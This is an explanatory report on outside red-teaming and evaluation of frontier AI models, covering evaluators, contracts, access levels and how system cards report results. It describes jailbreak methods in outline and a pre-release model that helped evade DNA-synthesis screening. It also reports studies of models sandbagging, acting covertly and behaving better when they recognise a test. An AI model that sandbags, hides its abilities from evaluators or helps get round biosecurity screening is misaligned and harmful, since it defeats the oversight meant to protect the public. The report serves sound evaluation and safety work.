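# Third-party red-teaming of frontier AI models: missing standards, evaluator independence and safe harbours

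## What is third-party red-teaming, and who does it?

In third-party red-teaming, people outside the company that built an AI model deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm. They aim to find problems while the developer can still fix them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic bring in outsiders to test their most advanced models, often in the last few weeks before release, and summarise the findings in a system card, a report published with the model. The outsiders mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or planning laboratory work with a virus, and for weaknesses in the safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account enforcement) that developers rely on to prevent harmful use. Most of this testing happens with the developer's consent. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing depends on companies voluntarily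 working with outside evaluators.

### Frontier models and red-teaming

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, though how near is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, includes a model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The two definitions cover much the same models. Both are based on general ability, so they exclude a specialised model that scores badly on general benchmarks even if it is dangerous in its own field, a gap that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators more often use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending, which are only proxies for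 capability but are easier to administer.

In a 2023 executive order, the Biden administration defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often carried out with the developer and under controlled conditions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition and describes three methods. Testers can write attacks by hand, use another AI model to generate them in bulk, or write some by hand and then use a model to produce more like the ones that worked. A typical attack is a long conversation that moves gradually towards a forbidden subject, or a request reworded in a way that the model's refusal training did not cover.

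### What a biologist can test

Several other activities go by the same name or a similar one. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one expert through all of them. Suppose a developer invites a biologist to examine a model before release.

She might start with a capability evaluation, which measures what the model is able to do. OpenAI arranged something like this for two of its 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and described it in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A panel of experts worked through biological scenarios of their own devising, from beginning to end, on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether a motivated beginner could get materially closer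 to doing the work competently. (A stricter version of the same question is an uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.)

Next she puts the same questions to the version that customers will use, and the model refuses. She tries again, writing a chemical compound in an alternative notation or breaking the request into parts that each look harmless. This is a safeguard test, and she learns little from it about what the model can do without safeguards. If the model refuses everything, she still does not know whether it could have answered, and if she gets through, the answer may be useless. Some testers therefore need both versions. For GPT-5, organisations working on biology and cybersecurity tested models with and without safeguards.

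An audit is broader than red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which assures outsiders that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A biologist working on an audit might check whether the developer's test questions about laboratory protocols cover the steps where someone trying to make a weapon would get stuck, and whether the results support the system card's claim about biological risk. A full audit would also cover information security, internal uses of the model and how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that full audits did not yet exist for frontier AI, though they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

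Evaluations can also test what a model tends to do (its propensity) rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety evaluation" for tests of propensity, which check whether the model did the right thing given a particular input. The input need not come from an attacker. For example, a wrong answer could hurt someone who asks for the right dose of a drug and means no harm.

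Organisations define "red-teaming" differently, which causes confusion. OpenAI uses the term only for stress tests of particular safeguards and says its biology panel was not red-teaming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses the term more widely. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* applies "expert red teaming" to any exercise in which specialists spend time with a model to probe its capabilities or safeguards, either by following a set scenario step by step or by pursuing an open goal such as "make a lot of money". The biology panel fits that definition. A system card that mentions "external red-teaming" without detail could therefore be referring to a safeguard stress test or to an exercise like the biology panel. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sensibly proposes that every evaluation report state whether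 its claim is about capability, safeguards, or how models compare under equal conditions.

### Inside, hired and independent testers

A developer's own red team can start earliest, knows the model best and raises no confidentiality problem, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend it for the first rounds and for cases in which legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away. The obvious objection is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, raised it at a 2024 workshop, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

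Third-party testers vary in how independent they are of the developer. A contractor brings outside knowledge but works on a task the developer has set, usually for the developer's money. OpenAI's published contract excerpts refer to the tester as "Supplier". A fully independent body would choose its own questions and answer to neither the developer nor the developer's customers. Government institutes come closest, but even they need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

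The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose, and its scheme helps to show how much of an outside check each one provides.

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may re-run a test, especially one whose result fell just short of a danger threshold. They may ask whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise requires real offensive skill or only a talent for puzzles. Or they may follow the whole argument from test results to the decision to release.
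- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim by different methods. The assessors either apply an evaluation of their own design or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Red-teaming in the narrow sense belongs here.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps to design a test.

The Forum describes supplementation as building specialised tests or adding capacity, more than evaluating safety claims. This work is useful, but a specialist who helped build the developer's test has not checked the developer's conclusion. Readers can easily miss this difference when a system card lists "external experts".

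At the same 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, described three forms of outside evaluation. The first was the company's Red Teaming Network, whose members look for new risks and stress-test systems. OpenAI turns their findings into new evaluations. The second was assessment by specialists in a particular area, including the government AI safety institutes. The third was independent research that OpenAI supports to improve evaluation in general, such as its collaboration with Stanford researchers on a public suite of language-model tests. A year later, OpenAI instead listed independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts, and treated red-teaming as a separate activity.

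The review of methods is the newest of these and fits the Forum's idea of confirmation. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it needed to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few organisations outside the large developers could test this. OpenAI ran the test itself and invited outsiders to criticise the procedure over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

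### The evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI, and most organisations in the field specialise.

- **Nonprofits.** METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how well models work on their own, and is best known for estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Transluce concentrates on white-box evaluation, in which testers can see a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. SecureBio assesses biological risks and runs a test of practical virology knowledge.
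- **Companies.** Gray Swan tests how well safeguards stand up to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Irregular evaluates hacking ability. Apollo Research, whose speciality is deception and "scheming" (a model covertly working against its developer), used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and setting up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents.
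- **Government institutes.** The UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and can draw on national-security expertise that private testers lack. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is considerably smaller. Both test models before release under voluntary arrangements, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes from the developer's side.
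- **Academics and uninvited researchers.** Most people who test frontier models have the same access as any customer. Some join a developer's bounty programme and earn a prize for what they find, while others simply start testing. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop about attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that extracted part of a commercial model through its public interface.

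### History before 2025

The name comes from the military, where a "red" team played the enemy in Cold War exercises so that commanders could see how their plans would fare against a thinking opponent. Computer security took up the idea in penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems. Brundage and colleagues stress that, unlike inspectors with a checklist, these testers look for failures that nobody anticipated and chain several small weaknesses into a serious one. The profession has since acquired written standards, including a 2008 guide from the US standards institute NIST.

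OpenAI says it began external red-teaming of its major releases in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. Testers got sexually explicit pictures past the filters by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the company recruited experts in the natural sciences and cybersecurity, as well as others to look for power-seeking and the ability to act autonomously. Among other things, they found that the model could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64. OpenAI then tested whether one model could pass a hidden message to another.

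Independent organisations appeared in the same years. TIME reported that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. The British government set up its institute in November 2023. In about its first year, it published results on four language models and carried out several pre-release tests.

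### What is still missing

AI testers adopted the adversarial approach of penetration testing but not most of its rules. Carlini, a former penetration tester, said that penetration testing had settled procedures for whom to tell about a flaw and when, whereas with an AI model he wrote a paper and posted it online. AI testers also have no common testing method. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that, without technical standards, assessors design and analyse their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. The UK AISI considers the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. A group of evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and issued a first standard, AEF-1, but it covers the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation rather than a testing method.

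The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. A developer decides who sees an unreleased model and on what terms, and an evaluator who embarrasses the developer may not get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions, even if nobody asks them to. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In the same month several developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Apollo Research welcomes this step in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warns that it may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions.

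Researchers who test without an invitation avoid that dependence but take on a legal risk. They often have to break the developer's terms of use to test a safeguard, and the developer can close their accounts or sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for such work, and called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing in good faith.

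## How does a developer engage outside testers, from contract to published result?

A developer that invites outsiders to test an unreleased model makes most of the decisions. It chooses the topics to test, the testers and the version of the model, drafts the contract, and later writes the system card. The public rarely sees the terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI has published a paper on how it runs external red-teaming and excerpts from its agreements, so its engagements are the easiest to follow step by step. Other companies may work differently.

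### Choosing the risks and the testers

The developer's staff usually draw up the first list of risks to test. Ahmad and colleagues justify this by saying that insiders have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. Ideally, the staff attach questions to each area, such as who might cause a harm and who would suffer it, and the outside experts then narrow or extend the list. Priorities depend on the product. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI worried more about misleading pictures and bias than about the scientific and hacking skills it had looked for in GPT-4.

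Testers who have room to explore can find risks that nobody listed in advance. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A tester working through a fixed set of forbidden requests could easily have missed this.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it also wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts according to their expertise, and to check whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case. This goes well beyond attacking a model, but OpenAI still chose what outsiders would examine.

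The problems testers find depend on their knowledge and background. Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying a team by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. The developer can recruit individuals, academic groups or specialist firms, but it has little basis for judging them. At the October 2024 workshop, Ahmad said that no clear framework showed which evaluators were trustworthy and on which subjects, according to Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre that helped to organise the event. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that evaluators show they can handle privileged access securely before they receive it, which favours organisations that have done this work before.

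Many testers have research or business interests of their own, so selecting them for early access also gives them a head start on their competitors. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and do not claim to have solved the problem.

### Confidentiality and pay

Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before OpenAI shares anything private with them. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but must first submit the text and get OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's reply and list no grounds for refusal.

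The definition of confidential information matters as much as the approval clause. It includes any version of a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, together with that version's outputs and whatever the evaluator produced by using it. An evaluator who tested a version that customers later receive is therefore in a better position than one who tested a version without safeguards, which the public never gets. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator could not normally tell readers what it had signed. (Under another excerpt the duty of secrecy lapses after two years, except for trade secrets.)

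In practice OpenAI does approve reports, and it lists work by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. Constantin reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 use softer language, under which a developer may request redactions. These principles are not contract terms, however.

Evaluators can bring their own terms. SecureBio conducts all its assessments under published principles that expand on AEF-1.

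OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as money, credits for using its models, or other help with the cost of running them, but gives no figures. Some evaluators decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, although the hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator. For individual red-teamers, who may spend days thinking like an attacker and reading disturbing material, Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and access to mental-health support.

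### The version, the interface and the paperwork

The developer decides which version of the model the testers see. Testing a snapshot without safeguards reveals the underlying risks early enough to influence later training. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that a snapshot from before the final stages of training is often awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A version with most of its safeguards is closer to the product, but may still lack the monitoring and account enforcement that would catch a persistent attacker after release. Only the released product has all of its protections, and by then the public is using it. A result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version was tested. The developer also decides how deeply testers can look inside the model.

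The interface also affects how testers work. Testers with access to an API, which lets their own software query the model, can send attacks in bulk. Those who use the ordinary product see roughly what a customer would see. OpenAI has built feedback platforms that display several answers side by side, with set questions for the tester to answer about them. These platforms produce structured data but push testers towards particular tasks, while a plain chat window encourages them to explore more freely.

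For agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, the test setup can determine whether the model succeeds at all. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI said it gives evaluators specific advice on getting the strongest performance from its models and asks those measuring capability to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. This probably makes the results more realistic, since the developer knows the model best, but it also gives the developer some influence over the test method.

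Testers usually record their findings in a format that OpenAI prescribes, entering the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for it. These records are easy to turn into further tests. The format suits single exchanges better than long ones, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that it will have to change for long conversations and for models that call on other systems, where the failure may lie in a whole sequence of steps.

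### From finding to fix

Once the findings arrive, the developer's staff compare each example with the company's policies to decide which count as failures. If no policy applies, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. In an ordinary engagement the developer makes the final decision, because only the developer can change the model.

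Developers can turn testers' findings into automated tests for later versions of a model. DALL-E 3's testers found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like some of theirs. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model passing requests to the image generator either refused the bad ones or rewrote them acceptably. Staff can rerun such a test cheaply, which helps to justify the expense of human testers. But the generated prompts will tend to resemble the testers' own, so finding a new kind of attack may still require a new human tester.

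### Crowd contests and bug bounties

Expert engagements are expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues doubt that smaller organisations can run them at scale. They mention public contests and bounties as another way to find testers.

In a crowd contest, an organiser sets targets and many people compete to make models fail. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a page for prospective clients, Gray Swan says it has more than 15,000 red-teamers and offers a flagship contest every quarter, plus custom contests on risks that a client chooses. It also picks top performers for private testing, and gives the client transcripts, severity judgements and the raw data on attempts. The page doesn't state how long a contest lasts or how much prize money it offers. The 15,000 figure covers the whole pool, so it doesn't show how many people attacked any one model.

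In a bug bounty, the developer publishes the kind of flaw it will pay for and must then check what participants send in. There is no fixed team, and participants work when they like. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again.

How a developer pays testers affects what it learns. OpenAI pays invited experts whatever the outcome, so a report that the model withstood two weeks of attack is a normal result. Contestants and bounty hunters generally earn money only for breaking something. They are good at showing that a vulnerability exists, but people who tried and gave up may leave no record, and without knowing the hours they spent, nobody can tell how hard the vulnerability was to find. Contests also draw on general skill at tricking models, which differs from the ability to judge whether an answer would help someone grow a virus. Ahmad and colleagues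 expect that judgement to require increasing expertise as models improve.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: three weeks from access to release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of an expert engagement on OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions close to what it planned to launch. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and final report, seven of them with the updated versions. When it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had access for eight days.

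OpenAI provided several versions of Astra with the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. One had its biological classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous material, switched off. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI has not released, lacked both these filters and the model's own trained refusals on biology. Others had the full safeguards that customers would encounter. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

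With the filters off, the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three points above its predecessor and compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on some other tests. These scores exclude questions that the model refused, so they indicate the model's knowledge rather than what a customer could get from it.

The important result came from a SecureBio test that asks an agent to get round the screening DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even with the filters off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and still helped with the evasion. SecureBio warned that the same help could work for a harmful sequence. After the interim report, OpenAI supplied a new version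 that refused every request with the filters off.

The versions with full safeguards blocked the task throughout, so customers would have been refused either way. SecureBio still wanted the gap closed, because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak and OpenAI might disable them for trusted users. A perfect score on the test that exposed the problem is good evidence that the fix works for requests like those in the test, but weaker evidence that it works for requests that look different.

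OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, and the card includes work by named outside testers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its description of a test by Sequitur Research, in which the model worked through a simulated laboratory workflow and modified the DNA of three harmless organisms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points to a subsection on misaligned behaviour that the UK AISI found.

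For about two weeks after the card came out, anyone deciding whether to rely on the model had only OpenAI's account of much of what outside testers had found. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 1 December, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. These later reports add details that a user needs. AISI, for example, ran its test with the cyber safeguards disabled and stresses that the results do not describe the public version. SecureBio's full technical report also reviews the engagement against AEF-1.

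An evaluator working under OpenAI's published terms cannot reveal the terms of its agreement, so readers learn what OpenAI paid and what the evaluator agreed to only if OpenAI discloses them. Readers also need the evaluator's own report to judge whether a system card summarizes the findings fairly.

### How companies report outside tests

System cards have no common format for reporting outside testing, and the level of detail may vary even within one company's disclosures. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international reporting scheme for AI companies, OpenAI says it includes third-party findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides which findings meet that condition.

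The overview of the GPT-5.6 card is an example of vague reporting because it describes OpenAI's effort rather than what testers found. OpenAI wrote that unnamed "external testers" had helped to look for gaps and that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. It also reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on many different requests. The overview leaves out a result from SecureBio. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The model also correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts.

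Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes in its executive summary that the model is far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", but the summary does not identify the testers, the method or the margin. The phrase is weaker than it looks, because it could describe either a thorough test that found the model incapable or a short test that failed to bring out what the model could do.

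Overviews and summaries have to be brief, so judging either company's whole card by them would be unfair. But many readers stop there and miss much of the detail that OpenAI recommends in its own playbook. Besides the kind of claim under test, the company wants evaluation reports to specify the exact version and its safeguards, the number of attempts, the time and computing power used, the methods used to elicit the result, and the checks for distortions such as refusals or cheating. A card could fit most of that into a short table for each outside test.

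### Secrecy and short deadlines

Developers have serious reasons for confidentiality. A published jailbreak can reach attackers before the company has blocked it, which Ahmad and colleagues count among the risks of red-teaming. Giving outsiders a model without safeguards is also dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need, and that developers protect their training data and model weights. It also notes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's test exactly if the method depends on trade secrets or on infrastructure the company cannot safely share.

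Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, argue that outsiders can scrutinise a developer closely even though many details should stay confidential. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. A developer could let a few members of the evaluation team read the most sensitive documents on its premises. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could then receive the full report while the public got a redacted version. The developer would be able to correct factual errors but not to unduly influence the conclusions.

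This answers the trade-secret argument well. The worry about jailbreaks justifies a delay while the developer fixes the problem. Neither argument justifies letting a developer block a finding that is only embarrassing, and the approval clause in OpenAI's published excerpts has no wording to prevent this.

Deadlines are also short because evaluators get the most relevant results from the version that customers will use, which exists only near the end of development. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers open-ended testing most valuable on models that are about to be released or are already out. Once the final version is ready, any extra testing either delays the release or takes place after it.

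Brundage and colleagues would instead spread the work over time. Evaluators would examine slow-changing matters such as governance in periodic deep reviews, return when a model changes or a serious incident occurs, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Each conclusion would come with conditions and would lapse when they no longer held. The Astra engagement gives some support for starting early. SecureBio delivered an interim report that left OpenAI two and a half weeks to change the model, and SecureBio then had time to test the change. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to open its models to outside scrutiny earlier in development. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators to work inside the company.

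## How does limited access affect what testers can find?

Most outside testers have black-box access, which means they can send a frontier model inputs and read its outputs but do little else. This can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one good demonstration is proof. Black-box testing gives much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a tester who finds nothing dangerous may have asked in the wrong way, run into a filter or run out of time. Deeper access therefore matters most for claims of safety, which developers want to make before a release.

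### What each kind of access allows

A researcher with an ordinary account tests the product with its safeguards on. Limits on the number of queries can also keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). According to Brundage and colleagues, providers sometimes switch, without telling anyone, to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, or update the model halfway through a test, which invalidates the earlier results.

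A helpful-only version gives the tester a better idea of the most the model can do. A tester who can also turn the filters on and off can tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help explain a vague reply. If the model first wrote "this looks dangerous", it may have the knowledge and be withholding it. All this still counts as black-box access, because the tester sees only text.

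With grey-box access, testers can see some of the model's workings and have some control over them. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples, is probably the most useful part. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, and it shows what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Testers may also see the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text. If a model produces a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a tester who asks a hundred times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but one who has the probabilities can estimate the risk without waiting for the answer to appear.

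White-box access adds the model's weights and its full internal activity, which is the numbers it computes to produce each word. Testers can train a probe, a simple classifier that checks this activity for signs of behaviour such as deception. They can also alter the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues cite research on open-weight models in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed.

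Even the weights do not directly show what the developer rewarded during training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

- Training gave it no incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to during internal use.
- The developer would detect any reasoning in that direction.

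Conventional red-teaming mainly addresses the claim about tests. To check the other claims, an evaluator needs training records, usage logs and knowledge of the company's monitoring. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could read the sensitive records and publish only a conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI in November 2026 but has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its access to part of one model's training, which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation.

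### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for testers, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. They designed the levels around the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

| Level | What testers receive | Questions they can try to answer |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and switchable filters; the system prompt and details of the safeguards; at least 20 working days | What can the model do with its safeguards off? Do the safeguards stop straightforward attacks? |
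| AL2: grey-box | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses; a detailed description of the developer's test methods; at least 20 working days | Could someone retrain the model to cause harm? How likely is a rare, dangerous answer? Where do the filters fail? |
| AL3: white-box | Everything in AL2, plus full internal activity and direct access to the filters; a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Is the model hiding an ability or reacting to the test? Do the developer's reported results hold up? |

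They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large increases in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

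AL1 is more generous than it sounds. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for at most 15 working days, though its access included a version without biology safeguards. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents are of little use to a team without time to read them. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because they allow a precise estimate from fewer samples.

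Sources already define the access levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts raw visible reasoning and the system prompt in AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without these.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

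Testers produce a false negative when they miss a dangerous ability that a model has, and a false positive when they report one that it lacks. Limited access could easily have led to a false negative in the Astra engagement. If SecureBio had tested only the versions with full safeguards, it would probably have missed that the early model would help someone evade DNA-synthesis screening.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the UK AISI that produced both errors. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests to conceal an ability. The other three did not sandbag but behaved oddly in other ways, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it could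 not train the models.

This team classified only one of five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers, largely because it relied on transcripts and prompting, and the models' odd habits looked suspicious. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single worked example raised the missed sandbagger's score sharply enough to expose it. But training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

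Fine-tuning was thus much better at preventing missed dangers than at preventing false accusations. That may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since it can fine-tune the model and measure the result without deciding whether the model was hiding anything. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that a model is deceptive. The team also had access to internal activity from the start and still did badly, so deeper access helps only as far as the methods for using it are reliable. (The experiment involved one detection team and models that people had built to fool it. Taylor and colleagues say it cannot provide general detection rates.)

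### The 2024 argument for white-box audits

In 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their biases affect which ones they choose. They may also misidentify the cause of what they observe because they lack crucial information about the model's design. Casper's group concluded that a rigorous audit may require both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents and records such as those about training. Apollo Research, which contributed to the group's paper, gives a related reason in a short note, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that an evaluator should find out whether a model behaves in a certain way and why.

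Access has improved unevenly since then. Some evaluators now see visible reasoning, and a few have studied models that companies use only internally. The best new evidence for Casper's argument comes from developers, who can run white-box tests on their own models. Much of it concerns whether models detect that they are being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has described models searching for grading scripts during a test and reasoning about what the grader wants. According to the summary of his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), he put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures don't establish a steady trend.

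Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on whether OpenAI's o3 behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the effect appeared in both directions, the evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is fairly convincing, at least for o3. Testers with standard black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

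Testers who read only a model's reasoning will miss cases where it suspects a test but doesn't say so. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, it found test recognition in the visible reasoning 0.8% of the time and unspoken signs of it in the internal activity 6.5% of the time. With a newer tool that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned a test. These percentages depend on how accurate the tools are, and probes raised false alarms in the UK AISI's experiment. Stronger evidence is that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

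Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's internal activity, its visible reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company's own testers use a method to suppress the model's recognition of tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent. More generally, it thinks outsiders should get every kind of access the internal team relied on, unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo makes money from evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but the rule seems reasonable. Developers have already built most of what it requires, and without it outsiders would have to check the company's conclusion with worse tools than its own testers had.

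IAPS, a policy research institute, warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that competition could push developers towards models that no longer reason in text people can read. Outside testers who depend on that text would then lose their main way of noticing that a model had recognised it was being tested.

### What testing the final checkpoint leaves out

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists two problems specific to testing the model alone at this late stage. It also lists a third, that models can recognise when they are being tested, which weakens behavioural tests at any stage.

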